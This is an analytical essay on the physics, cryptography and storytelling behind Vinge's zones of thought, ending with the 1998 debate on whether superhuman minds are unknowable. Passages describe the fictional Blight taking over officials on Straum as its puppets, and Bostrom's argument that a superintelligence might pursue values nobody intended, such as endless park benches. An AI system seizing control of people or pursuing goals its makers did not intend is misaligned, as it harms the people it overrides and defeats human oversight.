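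A public-key cipher such as RSA needs no couriers. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps secret a second key that unscrambles it. An outsider could work out the secret key only through a very long calculation, which for RSA means finding the prime factors of a huge number. By Pearlmutter's account, when Pham asks why the shippers do not use such a cipher, the others laugh at him because public-key ciphers are not secure in the Beyond.

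Faster computers alone would not make ciphers insecure. Suppose that scrambling a message with an n-bit key takes n³ steps and breaking the key takes 2ⁿ. Users are comfortable with 200-bit keys, and attackers can just barely break 100-bit keys. Now suppose everyone's machines become 1,000 times faster. Since 10³ is 1,000, users can make their keys ten times as long, 2,000 bits, for the same waiting time. Since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, attackers can break keys of only 110 bits. The best known attacks on RSA take somewhat fewer than 2ⁿ steps, but the number still grows faster than any polynomial in n, so the gap still widens as machines improve. If code-breakers win in the Beyond, something other than speed must have changed.

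Pearlmutter's remaining clue is a calculation that a ship's computer has to make before each faster-than-light jump. If the answer comes too late, the ship cannot jump. This is weaker evidence, because a computer that was merely slow would also miss the deadline. But the calculation would explain why faster-than-light travel and clever machines disappear at the same border.

The absence of machine minds in the Slow Zone is better evidence for his view, although he does not mention it. If the Slow Zone only made computers a million times slower, a strongly superhuman mind could still exist there. It would need eleven or twelve days for a thought that takes one second in the Transcend, but people who spend decades in coldsleep between stars could wait that long.

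### Other ways to lose a secret

Pearlmutter wrote that all this could have only one explanation, but others had already proposed a different one for the ciphers. In January 1995 Wei Dai argued on Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy, that people in Vinge's galaxy cannot trust any cipher that depends on a calculation taking too long to finish, because they have no idea how much computing power their enemies have. Another subscriber made much the same point a month later.

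Dai's explanation requires attackers whose advantage has no fixed limit, because users can offset even a very large speedup with longer keys. If attackers became 10³⁰ times faster and users did not, the attackers would gain about 100 bits. Users could restore the old margin by moving from 200-bit to 300-bit keys, which would take them a little over three times as much work.

Eric Hughes replied to Dai that same evening, saying he had asked Vinge about it a few months earlier. According to Hughes, Vinge had thought that advances in theory might make public-key ciphers ridiculous, and had not been thinking of relative computing power at all. Hughes thought Vinge "got lucky", since the computing-power explanation worked much better in the story. The report is second-hand, but it is strong evidence that Pearlmutter's version of the cipher puzzle was not Vinge's. A clever enough algorithm would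 break RSA in every zone, with no change in physics.

A quantum computer would also break RSA. In 1994, two years after the novel came out, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a machine could factor large numbers in a polynomial number of steps. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, and most specialists doubt that it is, so breaking RSA would not show that NP-hard problems had become easy. Pearlmutter remarked in a postscript that if people can build quantum computers, Earth may not be in the Slow Zone by his definition, and that these machines might even solve everything in NP.

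Nobody has ruled that out, but there is evidence against it. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), by the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a proof that a quantum computer searching blindly through N possibilities needs about √N steps. For a 100-bit key that means 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and users can cancel the gain by doubling the key's length. To do better, the machine would have to exploit structure in the problem, as Shor's method does with factoring.

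As far as anyone knows, quantum computers would also leave some public-key ciphers unbroken. According to a passage on Simon Willison's weblog (2026), a move from RSA and its relatives to ciphers built on different problems is already under way. After billions of years, the peoples of the Beyond would surely have made the same move. The passage also allows that we may live in "Minicrypt", the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world where all public-key ciphers fail but two people who share a short secret key can still write to each other safely. In such a world, the *Out of Band II* would need to carry only a few hundred bits. Vinge's buyers are paying for a pad as long as all their future correspondence, which makes sense only if they distrust every cipher that relies on a hard calculation.

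If NP problems were easy, that distrust would be justified, because anyone can quickly check a guessed key, which makes finding the key an NP problem. Pearlmutter's reading therefore explains the pad better than quantum computers do. But a machine that could solve such problems could do much more than break encryption. Aaronson wrote in the 2005 paper that people with this ability in its general form "would be almost like gods". In *The Limits of Quantum Computers* (2008), he imagines such a machine finding whatever patterns exist in stock prices, weather records or brain activity without any detailed understanding of the subject. It could also automate mathematical creativity.

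That fairly describes a Power, but it does not fit Relay, where the software cannot judge newsgroup posts without Ravna's help. Pearlmutter seems to have placed godlike computing one zone too low. The novel makes more sense if NP-complete problems become easy only in the Transcend and machines in the Beyond get something less. People in the Beyond would still have reason to buy one-time pads, because a Power might be listening. This reading keeps Dai's idea about unknown enemies and gives those enemies an advantage that longer keys cannot cancel.

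It also does not require undecidable problems to be solvable anywhere. In his 1998 reply to Damien Sullivan, Vinge wrote that he did not expect superhumans to "compute effectively with infinite numbers", and the usual schemes for solving the halting problem need infinitely many steps. This is not conclusive, because Vinge was discussing superhumans in general and added that such things no longer seemed "starkly impossible" to him. Hughes thought the novel did hint at powers beyond any ordinary computer.

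### Changes that would be enough

Whether P equals NP is a question of pure mathematics, as Aaronson told a reader in *Lens of Computation on the Sciences*, so changing the physics from zone to zone would not change the answer. Physics can affect only which problems a real machine can solve. Aaronson (2005) considered whether anything in known or proposed physics would let a machine solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Fortnow and Gasarch (2005) recommended the paper on their computational complexity blog and summarized its answer as "No."

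One failed proposal relies on relativity. A crew could leave a computer working on a problem, fly off at nearly the speed of light, and return after a short trip, by their own clocks, to find the answer waiting. Relativity allows this, but giving the computer exponentially more time requires the ship to get exponentially close to the speed of light, which takes exponentially more fuel.

A small change to quantum mechanics might be enough. A quantum computer can hold all 2ⁿ candidate answers at once, but a measurement returns only one of them. The computer can be programmed so that, if a right answer exists, the state of a single quantum bit changes by an exponentially small amount. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the computer can't magnify that difference. The physicists Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed in 1998 that it could if the equations had a nonlinear term. If each operation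 doubled the difference, about n operations would make it large enough to detect.

Aaronson is not convinced that this would work in practice, because the same operations might magnify tiny errors. He also mentions that most nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics would let people send signals faster than light. A single change to quantum mechanics might therefore give a region of Vinge's galaxy both an interstellar Net and broken ciphers, though not faster-than-light ships. It would not make undecidable problems solvable. Vinge cannot have got the idea from Abrams and Lloyd, who published six years after the novel.

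Time travel would also be enough. In a model by the physicist David Deutsch, whatever goes round a loop in time has to come out the way it went in. A programmer could build a circuit that takes a number, adds one unless the number solves the problem, and sends the result back in time as its input. If the problem has a solution, only a solution can go round the loop unchanged, so one appears without anyone having searched for it. The Beyond may allow this, because in relativity unrestricted faster-than-light travel lets people send messages into their own past. Vinge's characters never do so, and his physics would need an extra rule to stop them.

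Solving the halting problem would take a more drastic change. Some theorists have imagined a machine that does its first step in one second, its second in half a second, its third in a quarter, and so on, so that it finishes infinitely many steps in two seconds. Aaronson points out that in fewer than 150 steps, the time per step would shrink to the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and most physicists think it meaningless to talk about anything shorter.

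Aaronson suggests treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as a physical principle, like the ban on perpetual motion. Anyone who accepts this principle should also reject nonlinear quantum mechanics and loops in time. Then no real region of space could be the kind of Transcend Pearlmutter describes. Superintelligence might still be possible, because nobody has shown that it requires solving NP-complete problems quickly.

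### Colder places

Real physics gives the outer galaxy an advantage in computing, but a much smaller one than Vinge's zones do. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, start from the rule that a conventional computer at temperature T can process at most E/(kT ln 2) bits with energy E, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature doubles the limit. Starlight warms every solid object in space, and there is less of it farther from the galaxy's centre. In the outermost regions the limit rises with the square root of the distance from the centre, so a civilisation that moves twice as far out gets about 41 per cent more computing from the same energy. The improvement stops at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

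They suggest that advanced civilisations tend to migrate outward until matter becomes too scarce. This would help explain why astronomers, who have mostly searched elsewhere, have found no sign of them. They credit *A Fire Upon the Deep* with putting such civilisations at the galaxy's edge, "though without the thermodynamical rationale".

Ćirković and Bradbury assume that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so in their galaxy location changes only how much energy computing takes. A computer that moved from a warm room on Earth to the coldest place they consider could process about 110 times as many bits for the same energy. This would let the code-breaker in the earlier example break a key about seven bits longer. A mind that cared more about speed might not go outward. Vinge suggested in 1998 that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates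 are possible.

He also described a way to get the Slow Zone's "failed dreams" without changing any physics. He imagined that the best possible software performance grows only with the logarithm of hardware performance, an idea he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Every thousandfold improvement in hardware would then improve software by the same modest amount, much as it lets the code-breaker handle a key only ten bits longer. Vinge did not claim that this was true. If it were, it would hold everywhere, so nobody could escape it by moving outward.

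### The match and the brain

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Universal Fire*, objects to imagining that one law of nature could change while everything else stayed the same. He begins with a fantasy novel whose hero travels to the world of Norse myth and finds that his matches no longer light. Matches burn because of phosphorus, and living cells store energy in a molecule that also depends on phosphorus chemistry, so a change that stopped the matches from lighting would also kill the hero. Changing phosphorus would require changing the laws that govern electrons and quarks, and then the hero would no longer hold together as matter.

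A reader commenting on the essay applied this to Vinge's zones, which seemed to the reader to match people's ideas about the future rather than anything that could exist in a universe with one consistent set of laws. Yudkowsky replied that, as he recalled, Vinge had imposed the zones as a magical plot device.

A tiny nonlinear term in quantum mechanics might partly escape the objection, because it could transform computing while leaving matches and cells almost unaffected. But if the term differed between zones, momentum might not be conserved at their borders, since physicists derive its conservation from the assumption that the laws are the same everywhere.

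The Slow Zone is harder to explain, because human brains work there at full capacity and a brain is a physical object. A machine that copied one neuron by neuron would solve the same problems in about the same number of steps. A limit on complexity classes couldn't stop the copy from thinking without also stopping the brain, so the zone's rule would have to distinguish between them in some other way.

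Another commenter thought such a rule was possible. Some of Microsoft's operating systems reportedly recognise particular old programs and change their behaviour so that those programs keep running. A universe could likewise have extra rules that detect living things or technology and adjust the local physics accordingly. Someone replied that an intelligent designer might produce such laws, but undesigned laws would be unlikely to turn out that way. If so, the Slow Zone is evidence that somebody made the zones.

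## How the zones make room for a story

In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, McCauley (2009) asked Vinge why, fiction aside, humans are not surrounded by advanced aliens. Vinge replied that the zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible" and that he had no idea what the real answer was.

In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge said that the series turns the singularity into "something spacial rather than temporal" (the spelling is the interviewer's) and that each zone is a different stage.

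In Vinge's forecasts, the highest intelligence depends on the date, so a novelist who sets a story after the singularity has to account for superhuman minds everywhere, and one who sets it earlier has to leave them out. The zones make it depend on location instead, so a medieval ruler, a librarian and a god can all be alive at the same time, and a ship can travel between them in weeks or months.

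Vinge told Gizmodo that science fiction already had stories with three levels of technology. In these stories, visitors from a future that readers can understand arrive among medieval people, while someone more advanced stays in the background. He thought the film *Avatar* might count. In most such stories the author has to invent a reason for the advanced party to stay back, but in Vinge's galaxy the zones prevent it from coming down to the lower zones.

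According to Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, Vinge's earlier novels *The Peace War* and *Marooned in Realtime* solve the problem by dividing the world in time instead of space. Dividing it in space lets the people of the Beyond fly to the edge of the Transcend, though doing so is foolish, while the characters in *Marooned in Realtime* can't go back to see the event they missed.

The zones also let Vinge vary the amount of superintelligence from scene to scene. *Fire* has the most in its prologue, then descends toward a planet where the cleverest natives are packs of about human intelligence. The Blight has to leave most of its mind behind to follow, which gives the people in its way a chance. When even the reduced Blight is too strong for them, Pham moves the border. Vinge prepares for this by showing readers early that the borders move, but it is convenient that the rule that keeps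 superintelligences out can also defeat one that gets in.

### The empty sky

Vinge saw a real puzzle behind the fiction, the Fermi paradox, which is the question of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and more than ten billion years old. A ship travelling at a third of the speed of light, about the fastest anyone can go in Vinge's Slow Zone, would cross it in 300,000 years. Even a civilisation with a small head start has therefore had time to spread throughout the galaxy.

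Vinge called the paradox "the space-like analog of the Singularity". He told Blaschke that the two were almost "the dual of each other". In mathematics, two statements are dual if swapping a pair of ideas, here time and space, turns one into the other. We cannot foresee what follows superintelligence, and astronomers cannot see anyone elsewhere in space who has reached it.

If most technological species go through a singularity, many should have done so already, and their descendants should be out there somewhere. Perhaps they are, and humans cannot recognise them. Vinge was not satisfied with this explanation, and wrote in 1998 that the Fermi paradox would make better sense if intelligent species tended to destroy themselves.

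The zones offer a happier answer, in which the galaxy is full of civilizations, but they live farther out and cannot bring their fast ships or clever machines to Earth. In *Chapter 7* of the annotated novel, Pham tells Ravna about a captain who went looking for the elder races. The captain reasoned that they must live toward the core, where the stars are close together and black holes supply power. Twenty ships spent a thousand years travelling 250 light-years inward. One after another they fell silent, and Pham remembers the last of them "staggering around at about IQ 60" and fooling with the life support. The captain's argument was sensible, but it assumed that thinking works equally well everywhere. In a note to the chapter, Vinge reminded himself to mention that something like the zones had appeared in the Slow Zone's own fiction but hadn't mattered much to anyone.

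This is only a partial solution to the paradox. It explains why nobody visits, but ordinary light must cross the borders, since people on Earth can see stars in the outer galaxy. If anyone out there were rebuilding stars, astronomers in the Slow Zone should be able to see it.

### Meeting a Power

Vinge put the Powers elsewhere, but he still had to include them in the plot. The novel opens with "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." According to matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, this is Vinge himself wondering how to write a book in which some characters are post-singularity minds.

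For most of the book, Vinge keeps the reader at a distance from the Powers. The people of the Middle Beyond know them through news, rumour and scholarship. Newsgroups called Threats and Where-Are-They-Now carry the stories, and a student can take a doctorate in Applied Theology. In his notes to *Chapter 8*, Vinge considered adding a sidebar of "first hand" myths from the Transcend. Readers therefore learn what a well-informed librarian could find out, which does not include what the Powers are thinking.

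When a Power speaks, its listener cannot follow much. An adult explaining a mortgage to a six-year-old uses only what the child already understands, and a novelist could write the adult's lines without knowing much about banking. Vinge paraphrased one such conversation for Gizmodo, in which humans ask a Power for help against the Blight. The Power simplifies its answer to a dispute between neighbours and reveals nothing about what it does the rest of the time. It compares itself to a homeowner whose neighbour is poisoning the plants. It says it could help, but the neighbour has told it to back off and it does not want a shooting match, so it is sorry, and the humans will have to put up with him.

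For longer contact Vinge used a human intermediary, Pham, who wasn't in the earliest draft. He recalled that Ravna was originally a secret agent working against Straumli Realm, which in that draft was a warlike empire that had released the Blight to avoid losing a war. Her companion was an alien called Yrdnalf Scrubscooey. Vinge wrote as far as the fall of Relay before deciding that this version was unacceptably weak. Replacing the alien with Pham gave him "a direct witness" to the Slow Zone, the Depths and the nature of the Powers, who could describe all three in ordinary speech. In another note to *Chapter 8*, Vinge found it ironic that both he and Old One used Pham as a foil, "for almost the same purpose".

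One weakness of this arrangement is that a Power ought not to need a human spy. In his notes to *Chapter 7*, Vinge wondered whether eavesdropping from the Transcend might become exponentially harder with distance, so that Old One could not simply listen in. But then Relay could hardly keep in touch with the Fornax galaxy, as it does in the book. He also listed the Powers' interest in Pham in particular as a problem.

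More often, Vinge shows what a Power has done without explaining how. Blueshell tells Ravna about the officials on Straum who behaved as if they were somebody's fingers, but neither he nor Vinge says how the Blight got into them. As a result, characters spend a good deal of time in bars explaining things. Beside this scene Vinge wrote, "Too talky. Should show these things. Sigh." Two early readers accepted it, one of them because there seemed to be little alternative. Vinge also asked whether he had done too little to show why such a takeover was very bad, and one of these readers said he had.

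Finally, the Blight, the Power that readers see most of, is a weak one. Vinge told Gizmodo that it is not a high-performance superbeing but one of the few that try to make a living at the boundary between the Transcend and the rest of the galaxy, and "really, it's a bottom feeder". A greater Power would have no use for fleets or for puppets on Straum, so it would give the heroes nothing to run from. The book also has a version of the senile superman. On the voyage, Ravna tells Pham the story of Gods' Doom, in which a surge in the zones killed some Powers and left others with minds of about human level.

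### Cheating Vinge's Law

This indirection is a response to Vinge's Law, Yudkowsky's rule that a character cannot be significantly smarter than its author. But according to *Vinge law*, an online encyclopedia entry, Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters describes three ways to cheat.

One option is to plant the solution in advance. A heroine trapped in a cellar has to use whatever she finds there, but an author who needs a bicycle pump in chapter nine can go back and add one to chapter two. Vinge worked this way himself, using the tag RETRO in his manuscripts to mark comments about changes to make earlier in the story.

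An author can also choose the problems, giving a character only those she can handle, so that she seems able to handle anything. And an author can decide which plans work. Many plans that sound brilliant fail in real life for some dull reason, but in a novel the author can make them succeed.

*Vinge law* adds an observation by the science fiction writer Larry Niven that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Three months of five-hour days come to about 450 hours, so a character who answers in ten seconds appears to think roughly 160,000 times as fast as the author. Niven still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write. Yudkowsky thinks an author can sometimes get more intelligence out than the labour put in, but "cannot get something for nothing". He blames Hollywood's stock geniuses on lazy writers who try to depict genius without doing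 any thinking.

These tricks work only if the author can recognise a good answer. An author who would never find the answer on the spot may find it after three months, or see that it is right when somebody else suggests it. But a strongly superhuman mind would also have ideas whose merit the author could not see even after they were written down, and the tricks don't help with those.

Vinge can still suggest that such ideas exist. After Old One's death, Pham says nothing coherent for some time. While the others discuss which inventions to teach the Tines first, he turns from the window and says guns and radios. When Ravna asks why, he says only that he has seen it work on his home world. Readers may suspect that the advice came from some part of Old One. Vinge knew how the war on the planet would go, so he could make the advice as shrewd as he liked without showing any of the reasoning.

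### If superintelligence never comes

Vinge did not have this problem in the Slow Zone, which has no superhuman minds to portray. He could use it to work out a future he thought possible but did not expect, in which machines never think and technical progress stops.

He described how that might happen on Earth in his 1998 replies. He asked readers to imagine that it is 2050, no singularity has come, and someone has to write an essay on why it was obvious all along that none would. His own candidate was Murphy's Counterpoint, the logarithmic limit on software. In this scenario the Y2K problem, a fault in how old programs stored the year, is the first famous case of a large system "nibbled to death by rats". Each later attempt at something bigger fails, and the analysts of 2050 conclude that the designers kept trying to exceed a natural limit.

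Such a limit would not stop progress at once. Under Moore's Law, hardware capacity doubles about every two years, so its logarithm rises at a steady rate. Software would therefore keep improving steadily until hardware stopped improving. If physics allows hardware to improve by another factor of 10³⁰, that would take about a hundred doublings, or 200 years, which is not far from the "few hundred years" of progress that Vinge allowed the Slow Zone. This estimate is only as reliable as the limit it assumes, and Vinge called his wording of that limit "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

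If people kept building large systems by deterministic "software engineering", Vinge would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to nondeterministic, more biological methods for their most powerful hardware, he thought the singularity was likely, and within ten or fifteen years the best systems might be easiest to describe as animals. He expected people to accept an animal's unpredictability even where lives were at stake, and noted that they had done so before, giving Lassie as an example.

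By late 2026, this test favours the singularity. The strongest AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Walton's *A Finite Future* lists translating natural languages among the things that machines in the Slow Zone will never do, but machines on Earth now do it routinely. *LLMs through the eyes of Vinge* (2026) puts the computers of the *Out of Band II*, once the ship is stuck in the Slow Zone, at about the level of real ones in 2022. AI could still plateau, but it would have to be at a higher level than the computers Vinge gave his traders.

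Vinge also imagined what people would do with thousands of years on such a plateau. Pham's people, the Qeng Ho, operate several hundred ships, have settled thirty worlds and lasted almost three thousand years, and Ravna thinks no civilisation in the Slow Zone could be more extravagant. Their software is layers of older software, which they patch and refine but never replace. Walton, who uses Linux, laughed at their job title "programmer-archaeologist". In 1998 Vinge wrote that the prospect of 10,000 years of legacy software was "almost as intimidating as anything we are talking about".

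Vinge told Gizmodo that civilisations in the Slow Zone also collapse often, so people there become expert at starting again. Ravna's library in *The Children of the Sky* holds thousands of years of work by hobbyists on how to get from a medieval economy to spaceflight, including programs that work out which inventions a society can skip. She gives the Tines 1980s-style telephones before they have most of the inventions that preceded the telephone on Earth, and runs the whole network through her ship, making it a single point of failure.

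In *A Deepness in the Sky*, a society called the Emergents gets round the lack of thinking machines by enslaving trained specialists. It infects them with a controlled virus, a process called Focus, which leaves them able to attend to nothing but their work. *LLMs through the eyes of Vinge* compares these specialists with present-day language models, because they translate, program and analyse data all day, and sometimes hallucinate. If machines could do this work, the Emergents would have far less reason to enslave anyone.

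The characters of *Deepness* believe that these limits hold everywhere, but readers of *Fire* know they don't. Writing for Reactor, Walton called this "an incredible achievement". The other examples she could think of relied on history or myth, as when readers of a novel set in 1913 know that a war is coming, whereas Vinge's readers get their foreknowledge from another of his books. Noahpinion interprets *Deepness* as being less about the singularity than about the real slowdown in technology after the 1970s.

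Vinge once told Gizmodo, "I think in reality we're all in the Slow Zone." He had just called the zones a magical assumption, so he probably meant only that no region with more favorable physics exists. Taken literally, the remark would mean that superintelligence is impossible, but Vinge believed the opposite. In 2009 he had assured McCauley that his prediction of a singularity by 2030 was "on track".

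### Anderson, Banks and Reynolds

Reviewers have disagreed about how original the zones are. Amy Harlib, in Strange Horizons, called Vinge's galaxy "genuinely new and unique", while Clute traces it to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave*. In one episode, a starship's crew stray back into the region that hampers thought and can no longer understand the controls they designed. Much the same happens to Pham at the edge of the Depths, though Anderson's crew drift out again.

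But Anderson used the region to let superhuman minds into his story. Once Earth has left it, he gives people a clipped speech of hints and half-sentences and fills in the rest for the reader in brackets. He also includes a character readers can still understand, a farmhand called Archie Brock, whose mental disability the change more than cures. In the last chapter the cleverest people are leaving Earth to Brock and others like him, whereas Vinge puts his superhumans out of reach from the start.

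The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks kept his superintelligences in the story. Machines called Minds run the ships and habitats of the Culture, the rich society in most of his science fiction, and they chat, joke and sulk like people. Banks tells readers that the Minds have greater abilities but writes their conversation at his own level. They are very good company, but he gets no closer to portraying a superhuman mind than Vinge does. Many of the novels are set at the Culture's edges, where Minds send human agents to deal with less advanced peoples. Readers may wonder why the Minds need these agents, as Vinge wondered why Old One needed Pham. Banks also writes about old civilisations that leave the ordinary universe altogether. Clute notes that Banks took a darker view of such departures than Vinge did.

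Alastair Reynolds came closest to Vinge's device in *Terminal World* (2010), where the zones are districts of a vast spire called Spearpoint. Thirty million people live there, and the districts rise from Horsetown and Steamville to the Celestial Levels, where posthuman "angels" live. People need drugs to survive a move between zones, and one night the borders shift and the lights go out across the city. The hero is an angel altered to live lower down, so a superhuman being again enters the story in reduced form. But Reynolds uses his zones mainly to mix airships, steam engines and cyborgs in one adventure, and they seem to be damage that may be repairable. He has named Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* as an influence.

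Clute thinks Vinge was the only writer rebuilding space opera in those years who devised "a galactic architecture truly fit for stories to be told within". That seems right, at least for stories that need both ordinary people and gods. Walton considers the singularity "completely kooky" but thinks Vinge's belief in it led him to one of the best universes in the genre, just as the constraints of verse led Keats and Frost to some of their best lines.

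### What stays offstage

The zones did not let Vinge write the story that Campbell had called impossible. No chapter of *Fire* follows a person into a Power and stays there. Whole civilisations cross into the Transcend and, in Clute's phrase, disappear "from the realms of story beneath them". Vinge told Gizmodo that the Transcend has more variety than people expect of an empire, including beings like superintelligent plants, "if you can imagine", but he did not elaborate. The opaque wall that he had seen across the future is, in his galaxy, a boundary in space about 40,000 light-years from the centre.

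A harder objection is that the Powers Vinge does show are too easy to understand. The Blight wants control, the homeowner wants a quiet life, and Old One is curious. When Pham dies with Old One's remains in his head, he reports that its ghost is amused and that "seeing beyond the Powers was almost worth dying for" (quoted in Crosby). If superhuman minds were completely unknowable, neither Ravna nor Vinge could have any idea whether a Power was amused.

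Vinge has some defences. The Powers that people in the Beyond hear from are an unusual sample, because those with no interest in lesser beings never get in touch. A Power's stated reasons may be a translation for humans, and Ravna warns Pham that her own comparisons are not good. Old One's amusement reaches the reader through a human brain, which may have supplied the feeling. But the homeowner's excuse has to be accurate enough for the humans to plan around it, and if most Powers are indifferent to lesser beings, that is already a general fact about them.

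The novel is therefore consistent only with the mild form of the unknowability claim. Its characters can often tell roughly what a Power wants, but they have little idea how it will get it. Sullivan thought the zones were no more than an "explicit gimmick" to let normal humans exist and perceive "the glory of the Powers". Crosby found more in them, including a moral about how little Powers can do at the human level. Vinge's comments support both readings. He called the zones a gimmick himself, but he also wrote in 1998 that they gave him "a playing field" on which to try out different ideas about superhumans. He would have had no ideas to try out if he had thought that nobody could say anything about superhumans.

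## Are superhuman minds unknowable? Vinge and his critics in 1998

The American economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one point for long. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did. Those who did not included Good, who had first described the intelligence explosion, the physicist Freeman Dyson, and the artificial intelligence pioneers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September he, the commenters and anyone else who wanted to join debated the idea on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprinted eight of the thirteen comments.

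Vinge noticed that his critics mostly accepted that someone could build a machine with a mind equal to a human one, which most people he had talked to doubted. They objected instead to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He introduced his replies by reducing his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point is considerably weaker than "completely unknowable", the phrase he had used in an interview three years before.

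### Three claims under one name

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ideas in the word "singularity". The first, Verticality, is that technology at some point develops extremely fast. The second is that somebody creates a superintelligence. The third, Unpredictability, is that beyond a certain time people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but one could be true without the others. If a superintelligence arrived and technology developed extremely fast, but people could foresee much of what the superintelligence did, one could say either that there was no singularity or that Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom thought this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

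He called Unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that nobody can learn anything about the world after the singularity, however hard they try. If that were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell what a present action would lead to.

This does not prove the claim false, because people might be that helpless. But Vinge did not act as though he thought so. In his replies he called a slow transition "ever so much safer" than a sudden one and said he hoped for it. He most feared a sudden transition during an arms race, with two states spying on each other and taking very big chances in the final hours. By ranking transitions by their danger, he was already claiming to know something about what would follow them.

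Vinge regarded Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. His argument, which Hanson quoted on the mailing list, was that natural selection tests a design by trying it out in the world, people can test an idea in their heads several orders of magnitude faster, and computers will run such tests faster still. *Technological Singularity*, a version of Vinge's 1993 essay, makes the same argument and concludes that the new regime will differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

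Hanson answered by pointing out that progress sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains ran no faster. During the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster, but the rate of progress hardly changed. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to show an effect.

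The disagreement about how fast change would come affects the disagreement about whether superhuman minds are knowable. Hanson thought most people would agree that their descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine. Vinge expected that degree of strangeness within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Much of what sounds mysterious in his claim is therefore about how little time people will have to keep up.

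The philosopher Max More thought people would have more time than Vinge expected. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". If he was right, people would also learn something about a superintelligence by doing business with it. Vinge did not think this dependence would last. Replying to the novelist Gregory Benford, who had raised a similar point, he wrote that the "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure.

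### Park benches

Bostrom made some predictions of his own, and was fairly confident that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He gave no reason in his comment, but presumably almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy. Vinge had told Kelly, when discussing the Fermi paradox, that he was coming round to the theory that alien civilisations are too weird for anyone to interact with, because he could see humans becoming weird already. Bostrom's prediction is at odds with this, since it implies that even a very weird mind would spread through space.

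The lack of any sign of alien superintelligence is awkward for both Vinge and Bostrom. The galaxy is old, so either no superintelligence has arisen near enough to reach us, or Bostrom's most confident prediction, that superintelligences always expand, is wrong. Vinge later preferred self-destruction as the answer to the Fermi paradox, which would fit the first possibility.

Bostrom also expected economics to help predict what superintelligences would do. If several independent agents compete, those that waste resources will tend to lose them to those that don't, so economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. But he suspected that there might be only one agent.

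Bostrom's boldest argument was that predicting the world after superintelligence would mainly require working out what its makers will value. He reasoned that humans would build the first superintelligence, or become it, and so could influence what it wanted. Its technology would then let it reshape the world to suit. Bostrom denied that a sufficiently clever mind would rebel and adopt some worthier purpose, since that tendency is at most a law of human psychology. He thought a superintelligence's only aim could be to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, and found this implausible only because it is hard to see why anyone would build one.

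He called the result the track hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the most influential people will probably hold one of a fairly small number of values when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events are on the track to an attractor, they continue until they reach it, and the superintelligence arranges all the matter it has colonised into the structures that hold the most value. If the value is pleasure, the track ends in a universe with as much pleasure as physics allows. A forecaster who could not tell which track the world would take could still narrow the outcome to a few possibilities.

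But the list is short only if the builders give the machine the values they intended. Bostrom said so, and treated the alternative as a serious mistake that might not happen. People tend to make serious mistakes in situations like Vinge's arms race. If such mistakes are possible, the list has to include park benches and everything else that somebody could specify by accident. The hypothesis would still predict that the world ends up at some extreme, but not which one.

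Vinge attached to his replies a 1996 essay that raises a different difficulty, though he did not offer it as an answer to Bostrom. The essay begins with bacteria, which exchange genes across a huge range of types, so a strain can lose and still contribute to later solutions. Vinge compared the bacterial kingdom to a library containing about 4 billion years of solutions. Competition between companies is similar, since a failed company's knowledge can survive elsewhere. He imagined a posthuman world of billions of linked nodes, many of them superhuman, that combine into very large minds to solve a hard problem and then break up into smaller souls, "perhaps of merely human size".

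Bostrom's tracks depend on something keeping one goal for a very long time. If minds in the later world merge and dissolve as the work requires, it isn't obvious what would keep the goal. This casts doubt on the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because a goal can outlast the minds that pursue it, much as a company's goal can outlast its staff.

Bostrom thought that even someone who knew which track the world was on might be unable to calculate what arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and might have no idea how that pleasure would feel. He accepted that posthumans could in this sense be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish, but he thought ordinary humans could still usefully predict much of what posthumans do, and even much of how they think. He therefore conceded part of Vinge's point about understanding, which Vinge had illustrated with a goldfish, but very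 little of his point about prediction, which Vinge had illustrated with a dog.

### What no mind can do

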